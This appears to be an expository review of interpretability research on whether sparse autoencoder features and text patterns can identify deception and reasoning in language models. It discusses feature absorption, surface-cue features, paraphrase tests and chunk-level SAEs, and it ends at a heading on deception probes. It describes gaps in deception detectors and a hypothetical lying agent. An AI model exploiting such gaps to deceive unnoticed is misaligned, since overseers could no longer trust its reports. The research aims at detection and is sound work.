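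Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce the same activation at their last token, so the activation almost always identifies the text also. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because at least one choice of weights separates the two texts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two activations equal, and ordinary training doesn't move the weights to a point where they are. An engineer can still make two texts share an activation, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

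The researchers compared billions of pairs of texts on six models and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its activations at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation exactly, then does the same for each later position.

In an unmodified model, the full text and the final activation therefore each determine the other. Any difference between two internal states corresponds to some difference in the text, so every concept the model represents must have some trace in the preceding tokens. This is the strongest argument for text-pattern explanations, and it applies to deception and evaluation awareness as much as to code.

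### Why the rule may not be an explanation

The first difficulty is that a list of passages would be impractically long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token passages. A good explanation has to compress the list, and the argument doesn't guarantee that this is possible.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies how much longer a rule can be than the model it describes. It compares idealised transformers, in which each attention step picks out a single position, with formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for patterns over sequences with terms such as "previously" and "since". Such a transformer accepts a text if the projection of its final activation onto a fixed direction is positive, much as a feature is either active or inactive on the last token. A formula can describe the texts "ab", "abab",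 "ababab" and so on, for example, by requiring that the text end in b, that every b come right after an a, and that every a, except one at the start, come right after a b.

Every such transformer has an equivalent formula, but for some transformers even the shortest formula is exponentially larger than the model. The proof builds on a small transformer that can check whether a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in order, with a separator after each. It looks back from each separator to the previous one and tests whether the number has gone up by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues extended this method to build transformers whose size grows polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 5, that is over four billion. If a formula accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's length,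 so a formula equivalent to one of these transformers must have a length that grows at least exponentially with n.

Checking a rule can also be hard, because deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and nobody has shown that a feature for deception resembles them. The import pattern shows that some trained features have short descriptions, but the existence of a rule is no reason to expect a short one.

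A rule that fits the observed passages may fail on new ones, because many patterns agree on any finite set of examples and disagree elsewhere. The only rule certain to be right everywhere is "run the model and see whether the feature activates". That rule explains nothing, since it works equally well for a network with random weights.

Finally, the rule is specific to one model, because F depends on θ. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, a language model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The edited model completed it with "Rome" and generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. The change was shallow, since a prompt that began with Rome and asked for its tower did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. Still, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contradicts what the original model represents as true and at least partly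 agrees with what the edited model represents as true. A pattern that classified the sentence as a knowing falsehood could be right about the original model but would be wrong about the edited one.

### Trying to write a pattern for lying

In semantic regexes, the notation that Boggust and colleagues developed, the obvious pattern for lying is `[:field deception:]`, which could mean either words about deception or acts of deception. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with `[:field musician:]`, which they got for a feature that responds to names such as "Taylor Swift". A reader might wrongly expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" too. If `[:field deception:]` means words about deception, it matches "lie", "trick" and "con" in a dictionary, a police report or an honest confession. If it means acts of deception, it is no more help than `@{:context deception:}` was.

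The definition of lying shows what a better pattern would need. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris has moved to the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied by saying something true. Conversely, someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction isn't lying, even if there turn out to be none.

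Philosophers dispute parts of the definition. According to Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, it is widely accepted that a liar asserts something they disbelieve, while there is debate about whether it must also be false and whether the liar must intend to deceive. A pattern for lying therefore has to capture disbelief above all. Here are four attempts:

| Pattern | What goes wrong |
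|---|---|
| `[:field deception:]`, read as words about deception | It matches "She admitted that she had lied", which may be honest, and misses "Gris is hiding in the cemetery" |
| `@{:context interrogation:}([:field statement:])` | It matches Ibbieta's lie, but also every truthful answer to an interrogator |
| `@{:context contradicts an earlier document:}([:field statement:])` | It matches honest mistakes and corrections of an outdated document, and misses lies about anything the documents leave out |
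| `@{:context the speaker disbelieves it:}([:field statement:])` | It picks out the right statements, but a reader needs to know what the speaker believes in order to use it |

The notation allows the last pattern because any English phrase can go in the context slot. However, the elements of a semantic regex are supposed to match text, and disbelief is a relation between the text and the speaker, so the pattern is just a definition of a knowing falsehood written in this notation.

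A text pattern can describe a lie when the text records what the speaker believes. Sartre's readers know that Ibbieta is lying because the story includes what he believes, so "a statement that contradicts what the narrator has said about the speaker's beliefs" is a usable description of that passage. But a model that tells a user something false about geography may have learned the truth in training, so the contrary belief is stored in its weights and appears nowhere in the conversation. That model's knowing falsehoods still form a definite set of texts, as the argument from tokens implies, but a reader who has only the texts cannot see the disbelief they have in common.

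### Concepts and attitudes

Lying is difficult to describe partly because it involves an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". Chalmers distinguishes having such an attitude from representing a concept, such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Belief, desire, intention and supposition are different attitudes, and a system can hold any of them towards the same proposition.

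A list of active concepts may not show how the concepts combine. In Chalmers's example, "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, and the system might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The list may also leave out the system's attitude to what it represents. The system could believe that it is raining, want it to rain, or suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead.

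Suppose an AI agent tells a guard that a safe is empty. The agent might be honest or lying:

| | Honest agent | Lying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Active concepts | safe, empty, full, guard | safe, empty, full, guard |
| Belief | The safe is empty | The safe is full |
| Goal | The guard believes that the safe is empty | The guard believes that the safe is empty |

The agents share a goal and differ only in their beliefs. The same four concepts could easily be active in both, since an honest agent may also have considered whether the safe was full. If every label named a concept, even a complete and accurate list of labels would not reveal the lie.

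Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that would record a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. SAEs are promising for this because they don't need a list of concepts in advance. One SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time, and a log of those features would partly be a log of concepts. But no SAE could have a separate feature for every proposition, because just 10,000 subjects and 10,000 properties would make 100 million simple propositions, such as "Australia is hot". The model must combine its representations of "Australia" and "hot" somehow, and a list of active features doesn't show how.

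Chalmers leaves open the possibility that SAEs can find attitudes. A feature could correspond to a whole proposition, such as that some code is unsafe, or to an attitude, such as uncertainty. Researchers have also had some success recovering how concepts combine. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers describes, used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to determine which belonged together. This let them decode statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method covers only a few predefined kinds of statement, but it shows that activations can contain information about how the parts combine as well as the parts themselves.

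A feature label that names a behaviour can also be ambiguous. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for sycophancy, which means flattering people or telling them what they want to hear. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature might be part of a tendency to flatter, or it might represent flattery as a subject. Similarly, a deception feature could respond when the model reads about deception or when the model is itself planning to deceive.

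Philosophers have two main approaches to deciding what an internal state represents. They can consider what it carries information about, and so what usually activates it, or they can consider how the system uses it. Labels written from top-activating examples rely entirely on the first approach. Chalmers thinks this approach works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, where use matters more. If so, labels based on activating text are weakest for abstract concepts such as deception, even when they describe that text correctly.

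### How sparsity can favour a surface cue

These difficulties come from using text patterns to explain features, so they would remain even if researchers had a perfect method for finding features. SAEs add separate problems, because the features they find depend on the penalty for activating too many of them.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed one of these problems in a simplified model, before testing real features by inserting words and rewording text. Their subject was reasoning, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that comes with a stable cue and otherwise varies a great deal. They write the activation as

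h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, including the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 directions perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. Its expected squared length is 1, so b sets the overall size of the varying part. Along each of these k − 1 directions, the varying part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = b/√(k − 1).

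The SAE has a feature for each of the k directions, so it could rebuild h perfectly if there were no penalty. Its task is to choose feature strengths z₁, …, z_k that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. (λ plays the role of α in the SAE formula given earlier.) Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be chosen separately. If x is the part of h along one direction, the quantity to minimise is

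(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is between 0 and λ/2, this solution would be negative, so the best choice is z = 0. The same reasoning applies to negative values with the signs reversed. The penalty therefore acts as a soft threshold, which sets values with magnitude below λ/2 to zero and moves all others towards zero by λ/2.

The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it survives as a − λ/2 as long as a is larger than λ/2. The varying part is divided among many directions, and each portion has to pass the threshold by itself. The threshold, measured in standard deviations, is

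u = (λ/2)/σ = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

As the number of directions grows, each portion shrinks and u rises. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what survives is at most b²Ψ(u), where

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u

The expected squared length of the varying part was b² to begin with, so Ψ(u) is an upper limit on the share that survives. Their proof also contains an exact formula, which gives smaller numbers. For λ/b = 0.5, the results are:

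| Varying dimensions (k − 1) | u | Upper limit on the share that survives | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as strong as the whole varying part (a = b), it keeps 75% of its strength, or 56% of its squared length, in every row. With 144 varying dimensions, the code consists almost entirely of the cue, even though the two parts contributed equally to the activation.

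The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty. If λ/b is 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 35% of the varying part survives with 144 dimensions. Ma and colleagues also analysed SAEs that keep only the K strongest features. For these, the share of the varying part that survives is at most

K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With K = 32 and 144 varying dimensions, this limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. With 2,000 varying dimensions, it falls to about 30%. So for many newer SAEs, the theorem rules anything out only if the behaviour varies in a very large number of ways.

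The model is also simplified. It describes how an SAE with a perfect set of directions would encode an activation, but not how training finds those directions. It also assumes that variation is spread evenly, whereas real variation may fall into clusters. An SAE with many thousands of features could give a common cluster its own direction, which would then survive as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and accept that information about reasoning may be distributed across many features.

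For abstract concepts, the more important assumption is that the activations share only v₁, which does not have to be a surface cue. The theorem shows that sparsity favours constant directions over varying ones. If a model represents deception in the same direction however the deception is worded, the SAE will keep that direction for the same reason that it would keep "wait". Experiments are needed to determine whether deception has a constant direction.

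### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also cause an SAE feature to miss clear examples of a simple, stable concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found this with the first letters of words. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appears to respond to words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S".

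That component is only about a fifth as large as the one in feature 6510, but feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Chanin and colleagues found that switching off feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after they removed its "starts with S" component, so the model was getting the information about the letter S from the feature for "short".

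This happens because "short" always starts with S. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", so the activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, with a total strength of 2. It could also keep the "starts with S" feature off and have the "short" feature produce s + t by itself. The total strength is then 1, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

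Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty always favours this kind of absorption when one concept never occurs without the other. Suppose the general concept is present in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average total strength is 0.30 with separate features and 0.25 with full absorption. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. The SAEs recovered all four when the directions occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Absorption was weaker but still present when the two occurred together 95% of the time.

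The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and stronger sparsity, so training a larger SAE is unlikely to solve it. They warn that absorption makes features unreliable for detecting deceptive behaviour. For example, if a model's concept of phishing emails always occurs with its general concept of deception, the general deception feature might stay off for phishing emails. The top-activating examples would not reveal this gap, as with the exception for Twitter addresses in GPT-2.

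When one feature absorbs part of another, the SAE still encodes all the information, but some of it is in an unexpected place. In Ma and colleagues' model of the dimensionality effect, most of the varying part disappears from the code. Absorption needs a specific concept nested inside a general one and can occur with only two directions, whereas the dimensionality effect needs many directions but no nesting. Absorption makes a feature miss genuine cases, while the dimensionality effect can leave a feature with only the cue, so that it also responds to the cue where the concept is absent.

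The first-letter example also shows that SAEs and text patterns have different limits. "Starts with S" is about as simple as a text pattern can be, and the model has the information, since ordinary probes trained on the same activations identified first letters better than the best-matching features of any SAE in the comparison. Yet the SAE feature has gaps. An exact description of it would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and semantic regexes have no element for "except". Gaps in a deception feature would therefore be poor evidence that deception has no text pattern. A feature without gaps could still be impossible to describe from text alone if it tracked what the model disbelieves.

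## Experiments that insert words or reword the text

A feature that tracks a concept should respond when the concept is expressed in new words, and should not respond to the usual words when the concept is absent. Ma and colleagues, whose theorem shows how sparsity can favour a stable cue over a varied behaviour, tested real SAE features for both properties. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, does not respond to stock phrases such as "let us consider" where there is no reasoning, and stays active when somebody rewords the reasoning.

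### Choosing candidates by contrast

Researchers often look for features of an abstract behaviour by comparing text that shows the behaviour with text that doesn't. Ma and colleagues took their reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with the reasoning written out. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They drew 1,000 samples from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each sample. They then ranked the features by effect size:

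d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the typical spread of activations within each group. If the activations followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning passage had a higher activation than a random passage from the other group about 71% of the time.

The researchers took the 100 highest-ranked features in each configuration as candidates. Each configuration combined a model, layer, dataset and ranking method. The 22 configurations covered six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

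Even these candidates separated the two kinds of text only moderately. When the researchers instead ranked features by AUROC in one configuration, the best 100 averaged 0.667. The two reasoning datasets also produced mostly different candidates, with only 11 to 32 of the 100 features shared at the same layer of the same Gemma-3 model. A feature for reasoning in general should have appeared for both datasets, so many candidates probably reflected the style of one dataset.

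### Inserting words into unrelated text

To test for surface cues, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active, then inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. If a feature's top tokens were "First", "I" and "need", an altered passage might begin with those three words and continue as an ordinary news report. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words with them, or inserting two-word and three-word phrases. They calculated d again between 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, and classed each feature by its largest effect across the eight methods.

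| Class | Effect size | Chance that a random altered passage scores higher (bell curves) | Features per 100 in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 23 to 66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% | 6 to 16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% | 14 to 25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Below 56% | 10 to 55 |

The main result combines the first three classes. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens alone. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. These totals include features that barely responded. About 44% of the candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect, but only 1% to 8% did in the two older Gemma-2 models.

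For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the researchers also compared activation sizes. The candidate features' mean activation was 417 on unaltered passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature the inserted words produced only part of the response to reasoning. Some of the effect could also come from disrupting the text, because the comparison was with unaltered passages rather than passages containing three random tokens. Still, three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage, and a feature that tracked reasoning shouldn't respond strongly to them.

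### Writing counterexamples

The context-dependent features had passed the insertion test, so Ma and colleagues gave them a harder one. They showed a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that activated it strongly. Gemini guessed what pattern the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is text without reasoning that fits the guessed pattern. It counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
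- A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that keeps its meaning and reasoning. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For a feature with a maximum activation of 1,000, a false positive had to exceed 500 and a paraphrase had to stay below 50. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once three of each had succeeded. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

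Feature 14872 of Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage in which the writer works out how to share four bananas between two friends, using phrases like "I should divide". It was also strongly active on a passage beginning "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." But it was almost inactive on a paraphrase of the banana problem that included "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." According to Gemini's explanation, the feature responds to a first-person writer announcing the next step, whatever the subject.

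In the main configurations, 364 features remained after the insertion test. The researchers analysed 248 of them, at most 20 per configuration, and none passed. None of the 126 they analysed in the other configurations passed either. Gemini was highly confident in its verdict on 236 of the 248. Other features responded to formal academic phrases, to words such as "separately" and "individually", or to "the" in instructions.

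A small steering test also gave no sign that the features improve reasoning, but it is weak evidence and can't rule out that they play a part in it. The researchers took the three top-ranked features at one layer of Gemma-3-12B and added each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. Accuracy on a mathematics competition went from 26.7% without steering to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On hard multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of those science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that such strong steering often prevented the model from giving a usable answer.

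### How strict the test was

The activation thresholds were fair. A paraphrase that reduced a feature's activation to a third of its maximum, for example, would not have counted against it. The search was much stricter, because a few successes out of as many as 50 attempts of each kind could disqualify even a mostly reliable feature. The "starts with S" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied would fail on "short", although it clearly has something to do with the letter S. It would help to run the same procedure on features for simple concepts and see how many pass.

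Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Checking a tyre against its recommended pressure involves simple practical reasoning, so a feature's activation on it isn't clearly a false positive. Another feature was active on a passage whose writer considers where AI research is advancing. One paraphrase of that passage begins "Current trends in technology highlight Generative AI as a rapidly advancing field." This states a conclusion and leaves out the thinking that led to it. The banana paraphrase is better evidence because it keeps the calculation.

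The researchers' selection method could also have excluded the best candidates. The Pile includes scientific papers, which contain plenty of argument. A feature that tracked reasoning wherever it occurred would respond to those papers too, so it would show a smaller contrast and might rank below a feature for the phrase "I need to".

Finally, Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time. A model could represent reasoning through the joint activity of many features, none of which would pass the tests alone. They say that their results don't rule out this possibility, or features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself. They present the study as a warning about what selection by contrast can establish. The evidence supports that warning well, because most of the features this popular method selected responded to a few inserted words, and a search for exceptions found them for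 every feature tested further.

### From reasoning to deception

The warning applies to any "deception feature" that researchers find by comparing deceptive text with honest text. The two sets of text usually differ in vocabulary and subject as well as honesty, so the comparison may pick out features for secrecy, crime or apology instead. Researchers can easily adapt the insertion test to such a feature by adding "secretly" and "pretend" to a recipe and checking whether the feature responds.

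The paraphrase test is harder to apply to deception. Anyone can check that a reworded calculation is still a calculation, but a reworded lie is still a lie only if the speaker also disbelieves the new wording, which the text may not show. A paraphrase can easily turn a lie into a vague or technically true statement. If a feature for lying then stopped activating, it might be working correctly.

The experiments also used passages written by other people or models, so Gemma and the other models were reading about bananas and tyres and not necessarily solving anything themselves. Reading a deceptive passage and planning to deceive a user may involve different features, a distinction Chalmers drew for sycophancy. The 64-token samples are also too short to include both a document and a later statement that contradicts it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models internally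 represent their own deception. It does show how easily a researcher could mistake a feature that responds to deceptive-sounding text for such a representation.

### Making features look beyond one token

The problem may lie in how SAEs learn. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation at one token, and much of that activation concerns the current word and what is likely to come next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) thought it more likely that the usual methods are biased towards shallow patterns than that language models don't encode deeper meaning.

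Their remedy assumes that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token while grammar changes quickly. They set aside 20% of an SAE's features as high-level ones and trained these to stay similar on neighbouring tokens. If zₜ is the list of high-level feature strengths at token t, and s measures the similarity of two lists, training makes the following quantity small:

−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zⱼ,ₜ₋₁)) ]

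The sum runs over preceding tokens from the same text and from other texts in the batch. The quantity is small when zₜ is more similar to the list for the previous token in its own text than to the other lists. Without that comparison, the SAE could satisfy the requirement by giving every text the same high-level features.

On exam questions, the resulting features predicted a question's subject much better than ordinary SAE features did, and predicted parts of speech about as well. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, the active features changed at the boundaries, whereas ordinary features fluctuated from word to word. Yet for Gemma-2-2B, the labels of temporal and ordinary SAEs had the same average score, 0.83. As with the untrained models that Heap and colleagues tested, the scores did not reflect the difference, because "sentence endings" can describe one feature as accurately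 as "plant biology" describes another.

The assumption that high-level features change slowly suits topics better than deception. An otherwise honest report may contain a single false sentence, and a feature that responded only to that sentence would change abruptly where it starts and ends. Training would discourage a high-level feature from behaving this way.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, dropped the requirement that neighbouring tokens look alike. They noticed that features for concepts often respond at scattered points in a text. Their SAE receives only the average activation over one turn of a conversation, meaning one complete message from the user or the assistant:

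x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Averaging largely cancels out details that differ from token to token and keeps whatever is present throughout. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary SAE.

In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot had written that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The ordinary SAE had active features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had one labelled "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts" and another for wrong answers to puzzles of this type. These features might track errors, or they might track a kind of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong. Testing them on the same sentence with the answer 88 would help to distinguish these possibilities. Der and colleagues also chose the example by hand for the contrast between the two SAEs.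 Moreover, an error is not necessarily a knowing falsehood.

In a larger test, a language model judge read the labels of a turn's active features and tried to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with the most strongly active ordinary features, which preserve distinctive words. When asked which list of labels better covered a summary of the turn, the judge preferred the turn-averaged list to the ordinary one in 79.7% of cases. This preference disappeared when the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, but a second judge model preferred the turn-averaged features either way.

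Der and colleagues also looked for features linked to fabrication. They told a model either to invent facts confidently or to say only what it was sure of, then compared feature activations on the two sets of answers. The turn-averaged feature with the highest activation ratio between the sets was labelled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", nearly the opposite of fabrication. It may respond to questions about unknowable events, which chatbots normally decline to answer. A feature for chemistry answers with confident errors ranked eighth. The top feature from the ordinary SAE responded to prepositions and conjunctions in made-up narratives. Averaging produced broader labels, but ranking features by this ratio still favoured ones for the subject and style of the answers.

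### Encoding a step of reasoning

A step-level SAE works on one step of a written solution, usually a sentence or a line. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted the features to capture only what the step adds. The encoder reads the step together with everything before it and produces a sparse list of features. The decoder uses this list and the earlier text to rebuild the words of the step. The features don't need to store, for example, a number that the decoder can copy from an earlier line.

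The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features to predict four properties of a step. The table shows most of the results, which come from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500, and step-level SAEs built from a Qwen model and a Llama model.

| Property | Simple baseline | Better of two token-level methods | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
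| Correctness, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Logical soundness, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length of step, GSM8K (error, lower is better) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First token, GSM8K (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The step-level features gain by far the most on two surface properties, the length of the step and its first token. This is expected, because the decoder needs this information to rebuild the text. They gain moderately on logical soundness, and on correctness they do better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. Using a larger unit of text doesn't make features more abstract if training still rewards them for reproducing the wording.

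### Chunk-level SAEs

In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, responded directly to the study of reasoning features. They separated two choices that earlier redesigns had combined: how much text an SAE encodes, and what it has to predict from it. A chunk is a continuous stretch of 32 to 512 tokens, and they took pairs of neighbouring chunks, A and B, from the same document. The language model processed each chunk separately, so the activations for A contained no information from B. Averaging the activations in each chunk gives μ_A and μ_B. If f(μ) is the SAE's output for the input μ, the two main versions minimise these errors:

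Mean-Chunk: ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½ ( ‖f(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖f(μ_B) − μ_A‖² )

Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average it was given, much as a turn-averaged SAE does. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. The subject of A helps with this, but its exact wording helps little, because two passages from a document about volcanoes are probably both about volcanoes. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks. The researchers compared all three with an ordinary SAE and a temporal SAE, using the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, billion tokens of training text and dictionary size (65,536 features).

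They first estimated how many features were high-level. For 1,000 random features from each SAE, a language model examined ten strongly activating passages from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if one concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough by itself. The share was 17.2% for the ordinary SAE and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. It was 16.8% for the temporal SAE, so training neighbouring tokens to look alike did not raise the share.

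The comparison probably favours chunks somewhat. The judge saw whole passages without being shown where a feature was active, so a token-level feature that responded to one meaningful clause in each passage would be hard to recognise. Although "high-level" includes ordinary topics, about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features failed to qualify.

### Backtracking without "wait"

The more relevant experiment tested whether features would activate on reasoning written without its usual words. Wang and colleagues chose five types of reasoning, including planning, explaining a cause, and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. A hiker who turns round at a blocked route is backtracking even if nobody says "wait", and a sign asking visitors to wait at the entrance involves no backtracking.

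A language model wrote 500 passages for each type. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature per type from every SAE, and set each feature's cut-off so that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded it. For each of the remaining 100 passages, the language model wrote two new versions, one that removed only the cue words and one that removed only the reasoning.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages with the cue words removed. The features from the ordinary and temporal SAEs each detected under 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate they were allowed on unrelated documents. The temporal SAE had the highest detection rate when the cue words were present, so its features evidently relied on words that usually accompany reasoning.

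The test was harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The rewritten passages left out the words that most activated those SAEs' chosen features, as well as common cues like "wait". The passages without reasoning deliberately included those words. Nobody made a comparable effort to find and remove whatever triggered the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a useful detector has to work when the obvious words are missing. That is a good reason to value the 66%, but the design makes the gap between the methods look larger than it might in a neutral test.

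The researchers also averaged two rates across all five types of reasoning: how often a method detected reasoning without cue words, and how often it correctly rejected cue words without reasoning. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6%, the temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never responded would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning but correctly reject all the cue words without reasoning. The Joint-Chunk features are better than chance by this measure, but far from reliable.

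Cross-Chunk did best at a different task, finding a passage's neighbour from the same document among 749 candidates when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk training rewards representing subject matter because it persists across a document. A single lie or change of plan may leave no trace in the next passage, and the training does little to reward representing it.

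### Descriptions, tokens or both

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the label "reasoning" was wrong because it was an abstract concept inferred from a contrast between two collections of text. Gemini's revised descriptions, such as first-person planning with "I need to", were themselves text patterns, and passages written to fit them activated the features, as predicted. These features therefore seem to be the kind that a text-pattern explanation can describe.

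The chunk-level results suggest that using single tokens as the unit was also part of the problem. Wang and colleagues kept the model, layer and training text the same, and an SAE trained on averages found a feature that detected much of the backtracking without its cue words. The activations must already have contained the information that the token-level features missed. The chunk-level feature also has a short description, "a plan revised after an obstacle". This meaning can be expressed in many different words, and a reader can check the description against the passage. However, nobody has yet tested it with a search for counterexamples as persistent as Gemini's.

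Averaging can weaken signs of deception that appear on only a few tokens. If a direction has strength s on m tokens and zero on the rest of an n-token passage, its strength in the average is ms/n. A direction active only on a 10-token lie in a 500-token answer would keep 2% of its strength, and sparse training could easily discard it. In a 32-token chunk, it would keep about 31%. Averaging would work much better if an intention to deceive changed the activations throughout an answer, as an enthusiastic tone does. Whether it does depends on how models represent deception, and we can't settle that in advance by choosing a larger unit of text.

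## Tests of deception labels and deception probes

Public SAE collections contain plenty of features with labels like "deception and manipulation", and Anthropic has consulted similar features when auditing its Claude models. The obvious way to test such a label is to get a model to lie and see whether the feature responds. Researchers have done this with labelled features, and also with probes that they trained to detect deception. Both often fail, for at least three possible reasons:

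- **Wrong label:** the feature responds to something definite, such as stories about betrayal, but "deception" is a poor description of it.
- **Surface cues:** the detector responds to role-play, secrecy or odd-sounding claims, because these accompanied deception in the examples that researchers used to find or train it.
- **No single feature:** the model represents different kinds of deception in different directions, or spreads the information over many features.

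Researchers can rewrite a wrong label and reduce the influence of surface cues by choosing better examples, but neither fix helps if the model has no single feature for deception.

### The Secret Agenda game

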